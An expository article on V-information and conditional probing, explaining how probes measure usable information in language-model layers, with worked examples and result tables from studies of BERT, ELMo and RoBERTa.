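# V-information and conditional probing: measuring the usable information in neural network representations

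## What a probe measures, and why Shannon information cannot rank layers

V-information measures how much one variable helps to predict another when the predictor must come from a chosen family of functions. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as an alternative to Shannon's mutual information, which puts no limit on the predictor. One use for it is probing, which means training a small classifier on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what can be predicted from them. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) used V-information to measure what one layer of a network adds to a simpler baseline, in response to a dispute in 2019 and 2020 over what a probe's score means.

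### Layers, representations and probes

A language model such as Google's BERT first looks up a vector for each word, its word embedding, in a fixed table. The network's layers then update these vectors in sequence, each adding information from the surrounding words. The vector for a word at a given layer is the representation, R. For example, "record" is a verb in "they record songs" and a noun in "they broke the record". Its embedding is the same in both sentences because the table has one row for the word, but after the first layer the two vectors differ because the surrounding words differ.

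A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, Y, from the representation, R, while the network stays fixed. Here Y is a word's part of speech. A researcher takes a corpus in which linguists have marked every word's part of speech, runs the network over it, trains the probe on some of the resulting vectors and tests it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant for each part of speech and converts the totals into probabilities. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) first applies one or more non-linear layers to the vector, so it can fit more complicated patterns.

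A probe on layer 3 may tag "record" correctly more often than a probe on layer 9. Whether this means that layer 3 holds more information about parts of speech depends on how "information" is defined.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Suppose a corpus contains "record" 100 times, 75 times as a noun and 25 times as a verb. Someone who knows only these proportions has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether any one occurrence is a noun or a verb.

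Now add a clue: whether "the" or "a" stands directly before the word. Say that it does in 60 cases, all of them nouns. The other 40 cases are 15 nouns and 25 verbs, with an entropy of 0.95 bits. Averaged over all 100, the remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 bits. This is the conditional entropy, H(Y|R), with the clue in the role of R. Mutual information is the drop from one figure to the other:

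I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) = 0.81 − 0.38 = 0.43 bits

A probe does not have access to the true proportions. It produces probabilities of its own, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Imagine a probe that is certain of "noun" after an article and gives even odds everywhere else. Its loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 bits, a little above 0.38. The excess of 0.02 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. So for any probe

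loss = H(Y) − I(R;Y) + KL

Subtracting the probe's loss from H(Y) gives 0.41 bits here, slightly less than the true mutual information of 0.43 bits. Apart from sampling error, an estimate made this way never exceeds the true value.

### Has the probe just learned the task?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) started the dispute over what a probe's high score means. The network might already have separated nouns from verbs, or its vectors might merely identify the words and the probe might have learned the rest from its training labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb" without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from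 a representation that loses no information about its input.

They checked this with a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Record", for example, might count as a preposition in every sentence. A network could not have learned these tags from reading text, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

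They tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, using English text with 45 part-of-speech tags. On the first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but had a far greater capacity to memorise. Most of that capacity was unnecessary, since an MLP with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 still scored 97.2% on the real tags, while its accuracy on the random ones fell to 80.6%.

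The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read off the first layer and that the probe was using it. That is plausible, but selectivity does not show which layer represents parts of speech better, since a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify.

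Researchers still use the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into a run of the model. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

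### The argument from the data processing inequality

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) thought the question was confused. They argued that "how much information a representation has about a property" should mean mutual information if it is to have an exact meaning.

On that definition, every probe gives a lower bound on I(R;Y), and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest one. A researcher should therefore use the best-scoring probe available, however large, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. A control task gives even an ambiguous word like "record" one fixed tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. Selectivity penalises memorisation, which they regard as a real part of knowing a language.

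Their more radical conclusion rests on the data processing inequality. For any function f,

I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Applying a function f to a variable X cannot increase its mutual information with another variable. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is because mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes. If f renames the values of X one to one, those probabilities stay the same, and so does the mutual information. If f merges two values, the distinction between them is lost, and mutual information may fall.

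Applied to BERT, with S for the sentence, the argument runs as follows.

1. BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence, so I(BERT(S);Y) ≤ I(S;Y).
2. Assume that no two sentences, and no two positions in them, ever get the same vector. Then an inverse function exists that recovers the sentence from the vectors.
3. The inverse is a function too, so it cannot add information either: I(S;Y) ≤ I(BERT(S);Y).
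4. Each quantity is at most as large as the other, so they are equal.

BERT's vectors carry exactly as much Shannon information about parts of speech as the text does. None of the four steps depends on what BERT learned in training or on which layer the vectors come from. Layers 3 and 9 therefore carry the same amount, and so does an untrained network that maps different sentences to different vectors.

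The word embedding is the one exception, because it gives "record" the same vector in both sentences and so merges cases that the later layers keep separate. The resulting gap equals the information the sentence adds about the word's part of speech beyond what the word itself provides, which is a fact about English. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence, writing that probing with perfect probes could yield insights into language but none into the representations.

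### What they measured

They ran the experiment anyway, on multilingual BERT and eleven languages. They used fastText, a set of context-free word embeddings, as a control. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the one with the best validation loss. The gain is the loss with fastText minus the loss with BERT. Besides part of speech, they tested dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. All figures are in bits, and the published values are rounded separately.

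| Language | Part of speech: fastText loss | BERT loss | Gain | Dependency: fastText loss | BERT loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
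| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

BERT beat fastText in five of the eleven languages on part of speech. On dependency labels it won in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12%, in English. That 12% is a share of the labels' total entropy, 4.48 bits. FastText left 1.00 bit of that unresolved, and BERT removed more than half of it, though Pimentel and colleagues read these results as a modest contribution. Part of speech left little room for improvement because, by their rough estimate, knowing the word leaves only about 0.26 bits of uncertainty in English and 0.08 in Turkish.

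The negative gains are more revealing. In theory they cannot occur, since a contextual vector also identifies its word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to imperfect probes and limited training data, which in the equation above means a larger KL term for BERT than for fastText. They are surely right, but this means the table measures how well a particular kind of probe, trained on a particular amount of data, could extract the information. Mutual information takes neither the probe nor the amount of data into account.

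### The reply: encrypted texts and numbered sentences

Hewitt and colleagues accepted the inequality but drew a different conclusion from it, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They gave two examples of what goes wrong when it is treated as the goal.

One example is encryption, which Xu and colleagues had already used to motivate V-information. A document and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because unlimited computation could undo the encryption. In practice, the topic is easier to identify from the plain text.

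In the other example, every distinct sentence gets its own integer. "They broke the record" might become 48,213. The number determines the sentence, so it has as much mutual information with any property of that sentence as BERT's vectors do, but it doesn't help decide whether "record" is a noun. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* contrasts this numbering with an imaginary box that solves hard logic puzzles but writes its answers in two nonsense words. The output needs a little decoding, but the box has already solved the puzzle. Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like this box, and that a probe is the decoder.

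As Xu and colleagues observe, the data processing inequality suits the study of communication, where it limits how much information a channel can deliver. In machine learning, however, processing is meant to make prediction easier.

Pimentel and colleagues' conclusions follow from their definition, but they saw that it did not capture "ease of extraction" and urged the field to find a rigorous account of it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) called the 2020 result "rather unintuitive" and proposed a measure that depends on how much data the probe has seen. Processing can increase this measure, and the measure can be negative. With very few English training examples for dependency labels, for instance, probes on BERT and similar models did worse than a guess from label frequencies alone.

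Hewitt and Liang's original concern still applies. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, noted that a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a small KL term in the loss equation given earlier. "The representation is rich" and "the probe learned the task" are therefore different explanations. It also follows that if every contextual layer has the same mutual information with Y, any difference in loss between layers, apart from sampling error, comes entirely from the KL term, which Pimentel and colleagues treated as estimation error.

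Zhu and Rudzicz also claimed that control tasks and the fastText-style control are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their evidence is weak, since the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings.

### The assumption of injectivity

The tie between layers depends on step 2, that different inputs never share a vector (in other words, that the function from inputs to vectors is injective). Pimentel and colleagues defended this assumption by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences would be infinitely unlikely to share one. This is suggestive, but a trained network does not draw its vectors at random, and Pimentel and colleagues chose to ignore that real computers store numbers with limited precision.

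Better support came later from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-style models, different prompts get different final-token vectors with probability one. The proof assumes random initial weights, smooth components and a finite number of ordinary training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, which they defined as two vectors less than one millionth apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions at any layer of Llama 3 and Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits.

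The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. In the models it does cover, the vector at "record" depends only on the words up to that point, so it can preserve only that part of the sentence. One can also build exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two words identical embeddings. These limits do little to make mutual information useful for ranking layers, and stronger evidence for injectivity is stronger evidence that the layers tie on that measure. When a probe fails on such a model, Nikolaou and colleagues write, "it is not because the information is missing". The information is there in a form the probe cannot use, so a measure that ranks layers has to specify what the probe may do, as V-information does.

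## Choosing a probe family and estimating V-information

To compute V-information, a researcher chooses a set of allowed probes, finds the lowest loss any of them can reach with and without the representation, and takes the difference.

### Definitions

Xu and colleagues treat a probe as a function f that takes either a representation, r, or a placeholder, ∅, which stands for having no input. It returns a probability for every label, and f[r](y) is the probability it gives to label y. The probe family, V, is the set of allowed functions, which they call a predictive family. The V-entropy of a property is the lowest expected cross-entropy loss in the family:

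H_V(Y|R) = inf E[−log f[r](y)], over all f in V

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log f[∅](y)], over all f in V

Here "inf" means the minimum, or the limit that the losses approach if no single probe reaches it. V-information is the fall in V-entropy when the representation becomes available:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Base-2 logarithms give an answer in bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits.

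V-information depends on the best probe in the family, regardless of what a working system does with the same input. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have 1 bit of V-information, but one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

A probe family must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that if any probe in the family can output a distribution P for some input, the family must contain a probe that outputs P for every input, including ∅. Linear probes meet this requirement because setting the weight matrix to zero leaves only the bias vector, which can produce P alone.

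Without the constants, linear probes break the rule. For example, "record" is a noun 75% of the time, so the best guess with no input is a 75% chance of "noun", at a loss of 0.81 bits. If the representation is random noise, symmetric around zero, a linear probe without constants can do no better than even odds, at a loss of 1 bit. The V-information in the noise would then be −0.19 bits. Xu and colleagues show that families which break the rule can give negative values, and can also give positive values for independent variables.

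### What follows from the definition

If a probe family satisfies optional ignorance, V-information is never negative. The family contains a probe that receives R but always makes the same prediction as the best probe without input, so access to R cannot raise the lowest loss. If R and Y are independent, V-information is zero.

Unlike mutual information, V-information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If the family contains all fast algorithms, the input of such a function has far more V-information about the output than the output has about the input. Linear probes show the same effect. Let R be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y record whether R is zero. A linear probe extracts no information about Y from R, because the two non-zero values lie on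 opposite sides of zero and their effects cancel. A linear probe that predicts R from Y extracts 0.92 bits, which is all the mutual information between them.

Computation can also create V-information. Let a and b be two fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, and let Y be a XOR b, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Y is a fair coin flip, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit.

A linear probe on (a, b) computes a score, w₁a + w₂b + c, and converts it into a probability that Y is 1. The scores for the two matching cases, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for the two differing cases, (0,1) and (1,0). The two pairs therefore have the same average score, whatever the weights. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, the best choice is to set w₁, w₂ and c to zero, which gives a probability of 1/2 in every case. The loss stays at 1 bit, so V-information is 0.

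Adding the product ab as a third input lets a linear probe compute Y exactly, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab. The probe's loss approaches zero as its weights grow, so V-information is now 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit with or without ab, because ab is a function of a and b and gives an unlimited predictor no new information. A network layer that computes such a product makes Y available to linear probes.

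### When V-information exceeds mutual information

If V contains every possible function, the best probe outputs the true probabilities and V-information equals mutual information. A restricted family falls short of the true probabilities by some KL divergence. Let G₀ be the smallest divergence the family can reach without input and G_R the smallest it can reach with R. Then H_V(Y) = H(Y) + G₀ and H_V(Y|R) = H(Y|R) + G_R, so

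I_V(R→Y) = I(R;Y) + G₀ − G_R

Neither divergence is ever negative, so if G₀ is zero, meaning that V-entropy without input equals Shannon entropy, V-information cannot exceed mutual information. If G₀ is above zero, it may. G₀ is zero for classifiers that end in a softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, provided they have a trainable constant for each label, because these constants can match any set of label frequencies.

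A family for predicting numbers shows how large the excess can be. Let each probe output a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of R and whose variance is fixed at 1/2. The loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant, which cancels when we subtract the loss with R from the loss without it. Without R, the best mean is the average of Y, and the expected squared error is Var(Y). With R, the expected squared error is the variance that a linear regression leaves unexplained. V-information is therefore R² × Var(Y), where R² is the share of variance the regression explains.

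Suppose Y is an exam mark with a standard deviation of 10, so that Var(Y) = 100. Last year's mark explains half the variance, and the two marks are jointly Gaussian. V-information is 0.5 × 100 = 50 nats, while mutual information is −½ ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.35 nats. They differ because every probe in the family uses a fixed variance of 1/2, although the marks' actual variance is 100. The family's misfit falls from about 97 nats without the input (G₀) to about 47 nats with it (G_R), and this drop accounts for most of the 50 nats. Dividing all marks by 10 would cut V-information to 0.5 nats and leave mutual information unchanged.

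*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses a linear Gaussian family to measure what text adds to forecasts of a time series, and reports R² without the variance factor. R² equals V-information in nats if Y is first rescaled to variance 1, and it makes results comparable across quantities with different units.

A larger probe family can therefore raise or lower V-information. Letting probes multiply their inputs raises it from 0 to 1 bit in the XOR example, while letting them choose any variance lowers it from 50 to 0.35 nats in the exam example. Part-of-speech probes end in a softmax, so a larger family of them can only raise V-information.

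### From definition to estimate

In practice, a researcher has a finite set of labelled words and a training algorithm that may not find the best probe. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the family in advance. Hewitt and colleagues regard it as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, so the reasons for choosing it should come from outside the experiment.
2. Check optional ignorance. A probe with several inputs must be able to ignore each one separately. An MLP with a frozen, random first layer fails, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trainable weight can remove one.
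3. Train the probe to minimise cross-entropy, with as much data as possible, since the target is the best probe in the family.
4. Measure its average cross-entropy on held-out data. Accuracy is no substitute: in the XOR example a linear rule can classify three of the four cases correctly although V-information is zero.
5. Subtract this loss from the loss without input, which for a softmax family is the entropy of the label frequencies.

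Hewitt and colleagues estimated V-entropies in this way for RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, using linear probes and 17 part-of-speech tags. The V-entropy was 0.336 bits for the word embeddings, 0.118 for layer 3 and 0.131 for layer 9. The loss without input is the same for every layer and cancels in a comparison, so layer 3 has 0.013 bits more V-information about parts of speech than layer 9.

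Whether a gap this small is real depends on the errors in both estimates. Held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the trained probe's expected loss, but because that probe can be no better than the best in the family, held-out loss overestimates V-entropy on average. Loss on the training data tends to underestimate V-entropy, because the probe has fitted chance patterns in that data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that computing Shannon's conditional entropy directly from a sample likewise underestimates it on average.

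A difference between two held-out losses can overstate or understate the true difference in V-entropy. If both layers had a true V-entropy of 0.115 bits, and training left the probe's loss above that by 0.003 bits on layer 3 and 0.016 bits on layer 9, the published figures would be unchanged.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Suppose that log f[r](y) always lies between −B and B. With N samples, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

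|true I_V − estimated I_V| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The first term contains the Rademacher complexity, ℜ_N, which measures how well the family can fit random noise. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second term is easy to compute. Take B = 5 nats, so that no label ever gets a probability below 0.7%, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 samples:

2 × 5 × √(2 × 3.00 / 10,000) ≈ 0.25 nats, or 0.35 bits

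That is 27 times the gap between layers 3 and 9. Reducing this term alone to 0.013 bits would take about 7 million samples. Also, the bound is for losses minimised and measured on the same sample, whereas probing studies measure the loss on held-out data.

It is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical error is probably much smaller. Hewitt and colleagues' results provide a rough check, because they measured the embeddings twice, once alone and once in a double-width probe whose other half could add no information. The two V-entropies should be equal, and across five properties they differed by at most 0.004 bits (0.001 for the 17 tags). This suggests that the gap of 0.013 bits is larger than the variation between training runs, while the gap of 0.001 between layers 3 and 4 may be only that variation. The check would miss a shortfall that affects every run on a particular layer, and it doesn't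 account for random variation in which words were held out.

### A test with a known answer

No one knows the true ranking of RoBERTa's layers, so it can't be used to check the method. Xu and colleagues tried V-information on putting video frames back in sequence, a problem where the right order is known. They used videos from the Moving-MNIST dataset, which show two handwritten digits moving around for 20 frames. They estimated the V-information between pairs of frames, with the image-generating network PixelCNN++ as the family, and then linked the frames into the tree with the highest total V-information.

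In the standard dataset, the digits move partly at random, and the tree recovered the frame order perfectly. The deterministic version is harder because each frame determines all the others, so every pair has the same mutual information, just as every contextual layer of a network has the same mutual information with a property. A method based on mutual information therefore cannot recover the order. V-information still recovered it for frames less than 9 steps apart, since a nearby frame is easier to predict than a distant one. Beyond that distance the estimates became irregular, which Xu and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The experiment supports the central claim that a restricted family can distinguish cases with equal mutual information, but it also shows estimation error obscuring the smaller differences.

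### Simple or complex probes

The best reason to choose a simple family is that it preserves differences in V-information between layers. As a softmax family grows, the V-information of every contextual layer rises towards the same mutual information, and these differences disappear. Simple families also have lower Rademacher complexity and so tighter error bounds. Researchers can also use a simple family to express a precise hypothesis. For example, Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed that distances within a sentence's syntax tree appear as squared distances between its word vectors after a linear transformation.

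However, a simple family can miss information that takes little computation to extract. In the XOR example, a linear probe extracts no information about Y, even though a single multiplication would recover it. Pimentel and Cotterell call the restriction to linear probes arbitrary and add that there is no agreed way to measure a probe's complexity. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) favored the largest useful probe because they wanted the tightest bound on mutual information.

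The choice of probe family can even reverse a ranking of layers. Suppose one layer holds a and b separately, while another holds a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time. Linear probes get 0 bits from the first layer and 0.53 from the second, while MLPs get 1 bit from the first and still 0.53 from the second. Both rankings are correct, because each measures the information usable by a different family. A claim like "layer 3 has more information than layer 9" is therefore incomplete without a specified family. The objection that the choice is arbitrary is strongest when a researcher uses linear probes out of habit and then draws conclusions about information in general. Hewitt and colleagues take no side on which family is correct, but they mention a compromise from another 2020 paper by Pimentel and co-authors, which is to report results for several levels of complexity. That seems wise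 whenever the hypothesis doesn't determine the family.

### Counting the cost of learning the probe

V-information describes the best probe in the family, regardless of how much data it takes to find. Two layers can have equal V-information even if finding the best probe takes a hundred labelled words for one layer and a million for the other. Three other measures take the amount of data needed into account.

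In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who must transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. If they shared a trained probe, the number of bits required would be the probe's total cross-entropy loss. But the receiver does not have the probe, so the code length must also account for the bits needed to communicate it. In their online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code.

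They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random part-of-speech tags on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

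On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags needed a far longer code. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The first layer was more accurate than the second with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but its code was clearly shorter with both. Selectivity, by contrast, had been higher for the second layer. A different code that includes the probe's weights directly gave similar results.

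Code length grows with the size of the dataset, so code lengths for different layers are comparable only on the same data. The sender and receiver must also still agree on a probe family.

Bayesian mutual information, the data-dependent measure that Pimentel and Cotterell proposed, avoids the first problem. It starts from a probe with a prior, updates the probe on N labelled examples and measures how much the representation then improves the probe's predictions. This improvement starts at zero and, under certain technical conditions, converges to the V-information of the probe's family as N grows. In their English part-of-speech experiment, random word vectors lagged well behind fastText but slowly approached it, as expected if both only identify the word. In practice they replaced the full Bayesian calculation with a single best-fitting set of weights, so their curves are close to ordinary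 learning curves.

In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they take the one that minimises

program length + expected code length of the data under that program

Epiplexity is the length of this program in bits. The remaining bits, which encode the data, are the part that looks random to such an observer. A conditional version covers labels given inputs. The simplest estimate is the area between the training-loss curve and its final value. This is essentially the subtraction Voita and Titov use to separate the code length of the probe from that of the labels. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic and offer a more rigorous one that typically takes 2 to 10 times as long.

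Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the time a model takes to predict but not the computation needed to find it, so the best member of the family may be one that nobody could train. This matters more for large MLPs than for linear probes, whose loss is convex, so training can get close to the best probe given enough data. They use epiplexity to compare training datasets, where higher is better. A researcher would want low epiplexity from a probe, since a short program means that little was left to learn.

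## Measuring what a layer adds to a baseline

Layer 3 of RoBERTa has a V-entropy of only 0.118 bits for parts of speech, but much of what a probe uses there was already in the word embedding. "The" is an article in every sentence, for example, so its embedding is enough to identify its part of speech without context. To measure what a layer adds, researchers compare the layer with a baseline, B, usually the embedding.

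### Where baselined probing fails

The common method is baselined probing, which trains one probe on the layer and another on the baseline and subtracts the scores:

baselined score = score(R) − score(B)

Hewitt shows how subtracting the baseline's accuracy can mislead, using a sentence in which "record" occurs as both a noun and a verb. "They record the record" is consistent with Hewitt's figures. A probe on the embeddings must give both occurrences the same tag, so it picks the more common one, noun, and tags three of the four words correctly (75%). A representation R could store a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word, and otherwise be a vector of zeros. By Hewitt's count, R identifies only the verb, for an accuracy of 25%. The baselined score is then 25 − 75 = −50 points, although R supplies exactly the answer that the embedding lacks.

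The same thing can happen when the score is measured in bits. Suppose a text contains two ambiguous words equally often: "plan", which is a noun 90% of the time, and "walk", which is a verb 90% of the time. With no input, the uncertainty between noun and verb is 1 bit. Knowing the word reduces this to 0.47 bits. Knowing R instead of the word reduces it only to 0.90 bits, because R is zero in 90% of cases, and in those cases nouns and verbs are equally common. The baselined score is 0.47 − 0.90 = −0.43 bits.

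### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues proposed giving the baseline to both probes. Their method, conditional probing, has four steps.

1. Train a probe on [B; 0], which is the baseline vector followed by as many zeros as R has entries.
2. Train a second probe from the same family on [B; R], the two vectors joined end to end.
3. Measure the cross-entropy loss of both on held-out data.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first.

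The second probe can predict the usual cases from the embedding, so R has to supply only the information that the embedding lacks. In the four-word sentence, adding R raises accuracy from 75% to 100%, so R's measured contribution is 25 points. In the text with "plan" and "walk", the second probe uses R when R is not zero and the word when R is zero. Its loss approaches zero, so R's measured contribution is all 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remained given the word alone.

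Conditional probing estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

### Several inputs without a null symbol

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for a single input and used ∅ to represent a missing input. With two inputs, a probe would have to accept ∅ in place of either input or both, and optional ignorance would need a separate condition for each set of inputs that might be missing. The number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

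Hewitt and colleagues therefore dropped the symbol. In their version, a constant, such as a vector of zeros, replaces a missing input, and one condition covers every case. For any probe f in the family, any split of its inputs into known and unknown, and any fixed values for the unknown inputs, the family must also contain a probe f′ that ignores the unknown inputs and gives the same output as f does with those fixed values.

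Linear probes satisfy this condition because, as with a single input, we can set the weights on an unknown input to zero and add the effect of that input's fixed value to the constants. For the same reason, the zeros in [B; 0] are an arbitrary choice.

The new definition gives the same V-entropies as the old one when there is only one input. With several inputs, conditional V-information is never negative, and it is zero if R is independent of the pair (B, Y). If R is independent of Y but not of the pair, conditional V-information can be positive, because R may help predict Y only when combined with B.

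### The gap between the two scores

Writing both scores as V-entropies shows how they differ:

conditional = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

baselined = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R)

conditional − baselined = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|B,R) = I_V(B→Y|R)

The gap is the information that the probe can get from the baseline but not from the layer. For "plan" and "walk" it is 0.47 − (−0.43) = 0.90 bits, which is all the uncertainty that remains when the probe uses only R.

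For mutual information, this gap vanishes whenever B is a function of R. Knowing R then means knowing B, so adding B cannot reduce the uncertainty about Y, and I(B;Y|R) = 0. A contextual vector that identifies its word also determines the word's embedding. Pimentel and colleagues could therefore define BERT's gain as a conditional mutual information and still estimate it with two separate probes. This shortcut fails with linear probes, because a layer may determine the embedding even when a linear function cannot recover the useful part of it from that layer.

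*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) derives the same gap for scores measured as R² and describes it as information the representation has discarded. That is correct for unlimited predictors, but when the probe is linear, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot use.

### Results for ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo and RoBERTa-base, using each network's embedding layer as the baseline. They tested five properties of English text: coarse part of speech (17 tags), finer English-specific part of speech, dependency labels, named entities such as people and places, and whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment. All probes were linear with a softmax. For sentiment, the probe received the average of the sentence's word vectors.

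In 2019, Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first layer does better than its second on part of speech because it makes the word itself easier to identify. The ELMo results, measured in bits, address this question.

| Property | Baselined: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
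| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, the first layer's lead falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits once both probes have the embedding. The embedding therefore accounts for about half of the lead, though this is a rough estimate because the figures have only two decimals. For dependency labels, the lead falls from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

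RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers show the trend in more detail. For coarse part of speech, the V-entropy is 0.336 bits with the embedding alone, 0.117 with layer 4 and 0.161 with layer 12. Baselined information therefore falls 20%, from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 at layer 12. In the double-width probes, the V-entropy is 0.335 bits with the embedding and zeros, 0.109 with the embedding and layer 4, and 0.116 with the embedding and layer 12. Conditional information therefore falls only 3%, from 0.226 to 0.219 bits.

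The next table repeats this calculation for all five properties, from the layer with the lowest single-layer V-entropy to the last layer. For entities, two other layers tie for the lowest V-entropy.

| Property | Layers | Baselined (bits) | Change | Conditional (bits) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 4 to 12 | 0.219 to 0.175 | −0.044 | 0.226 to 0.219 | −0.007 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 4 to 12 | 0.212 to 0.162 | −0.050 | 0.219 to 0.213 | −0.006 |
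| Dependency label | 4 to 12 | 0.841 to 0.722 | −0.119 | 0.873 to 0.784 | −0.089 |
| Named entity | 4 to 12 | 0.224 to 0.200 | −0.024 | 0.227 to 0.206 | −0.021 |
| Sentiment | 7 to 12 | 0.181 to 0.060 | −0.121 | 0.188 to 0.076 | −0.112 |

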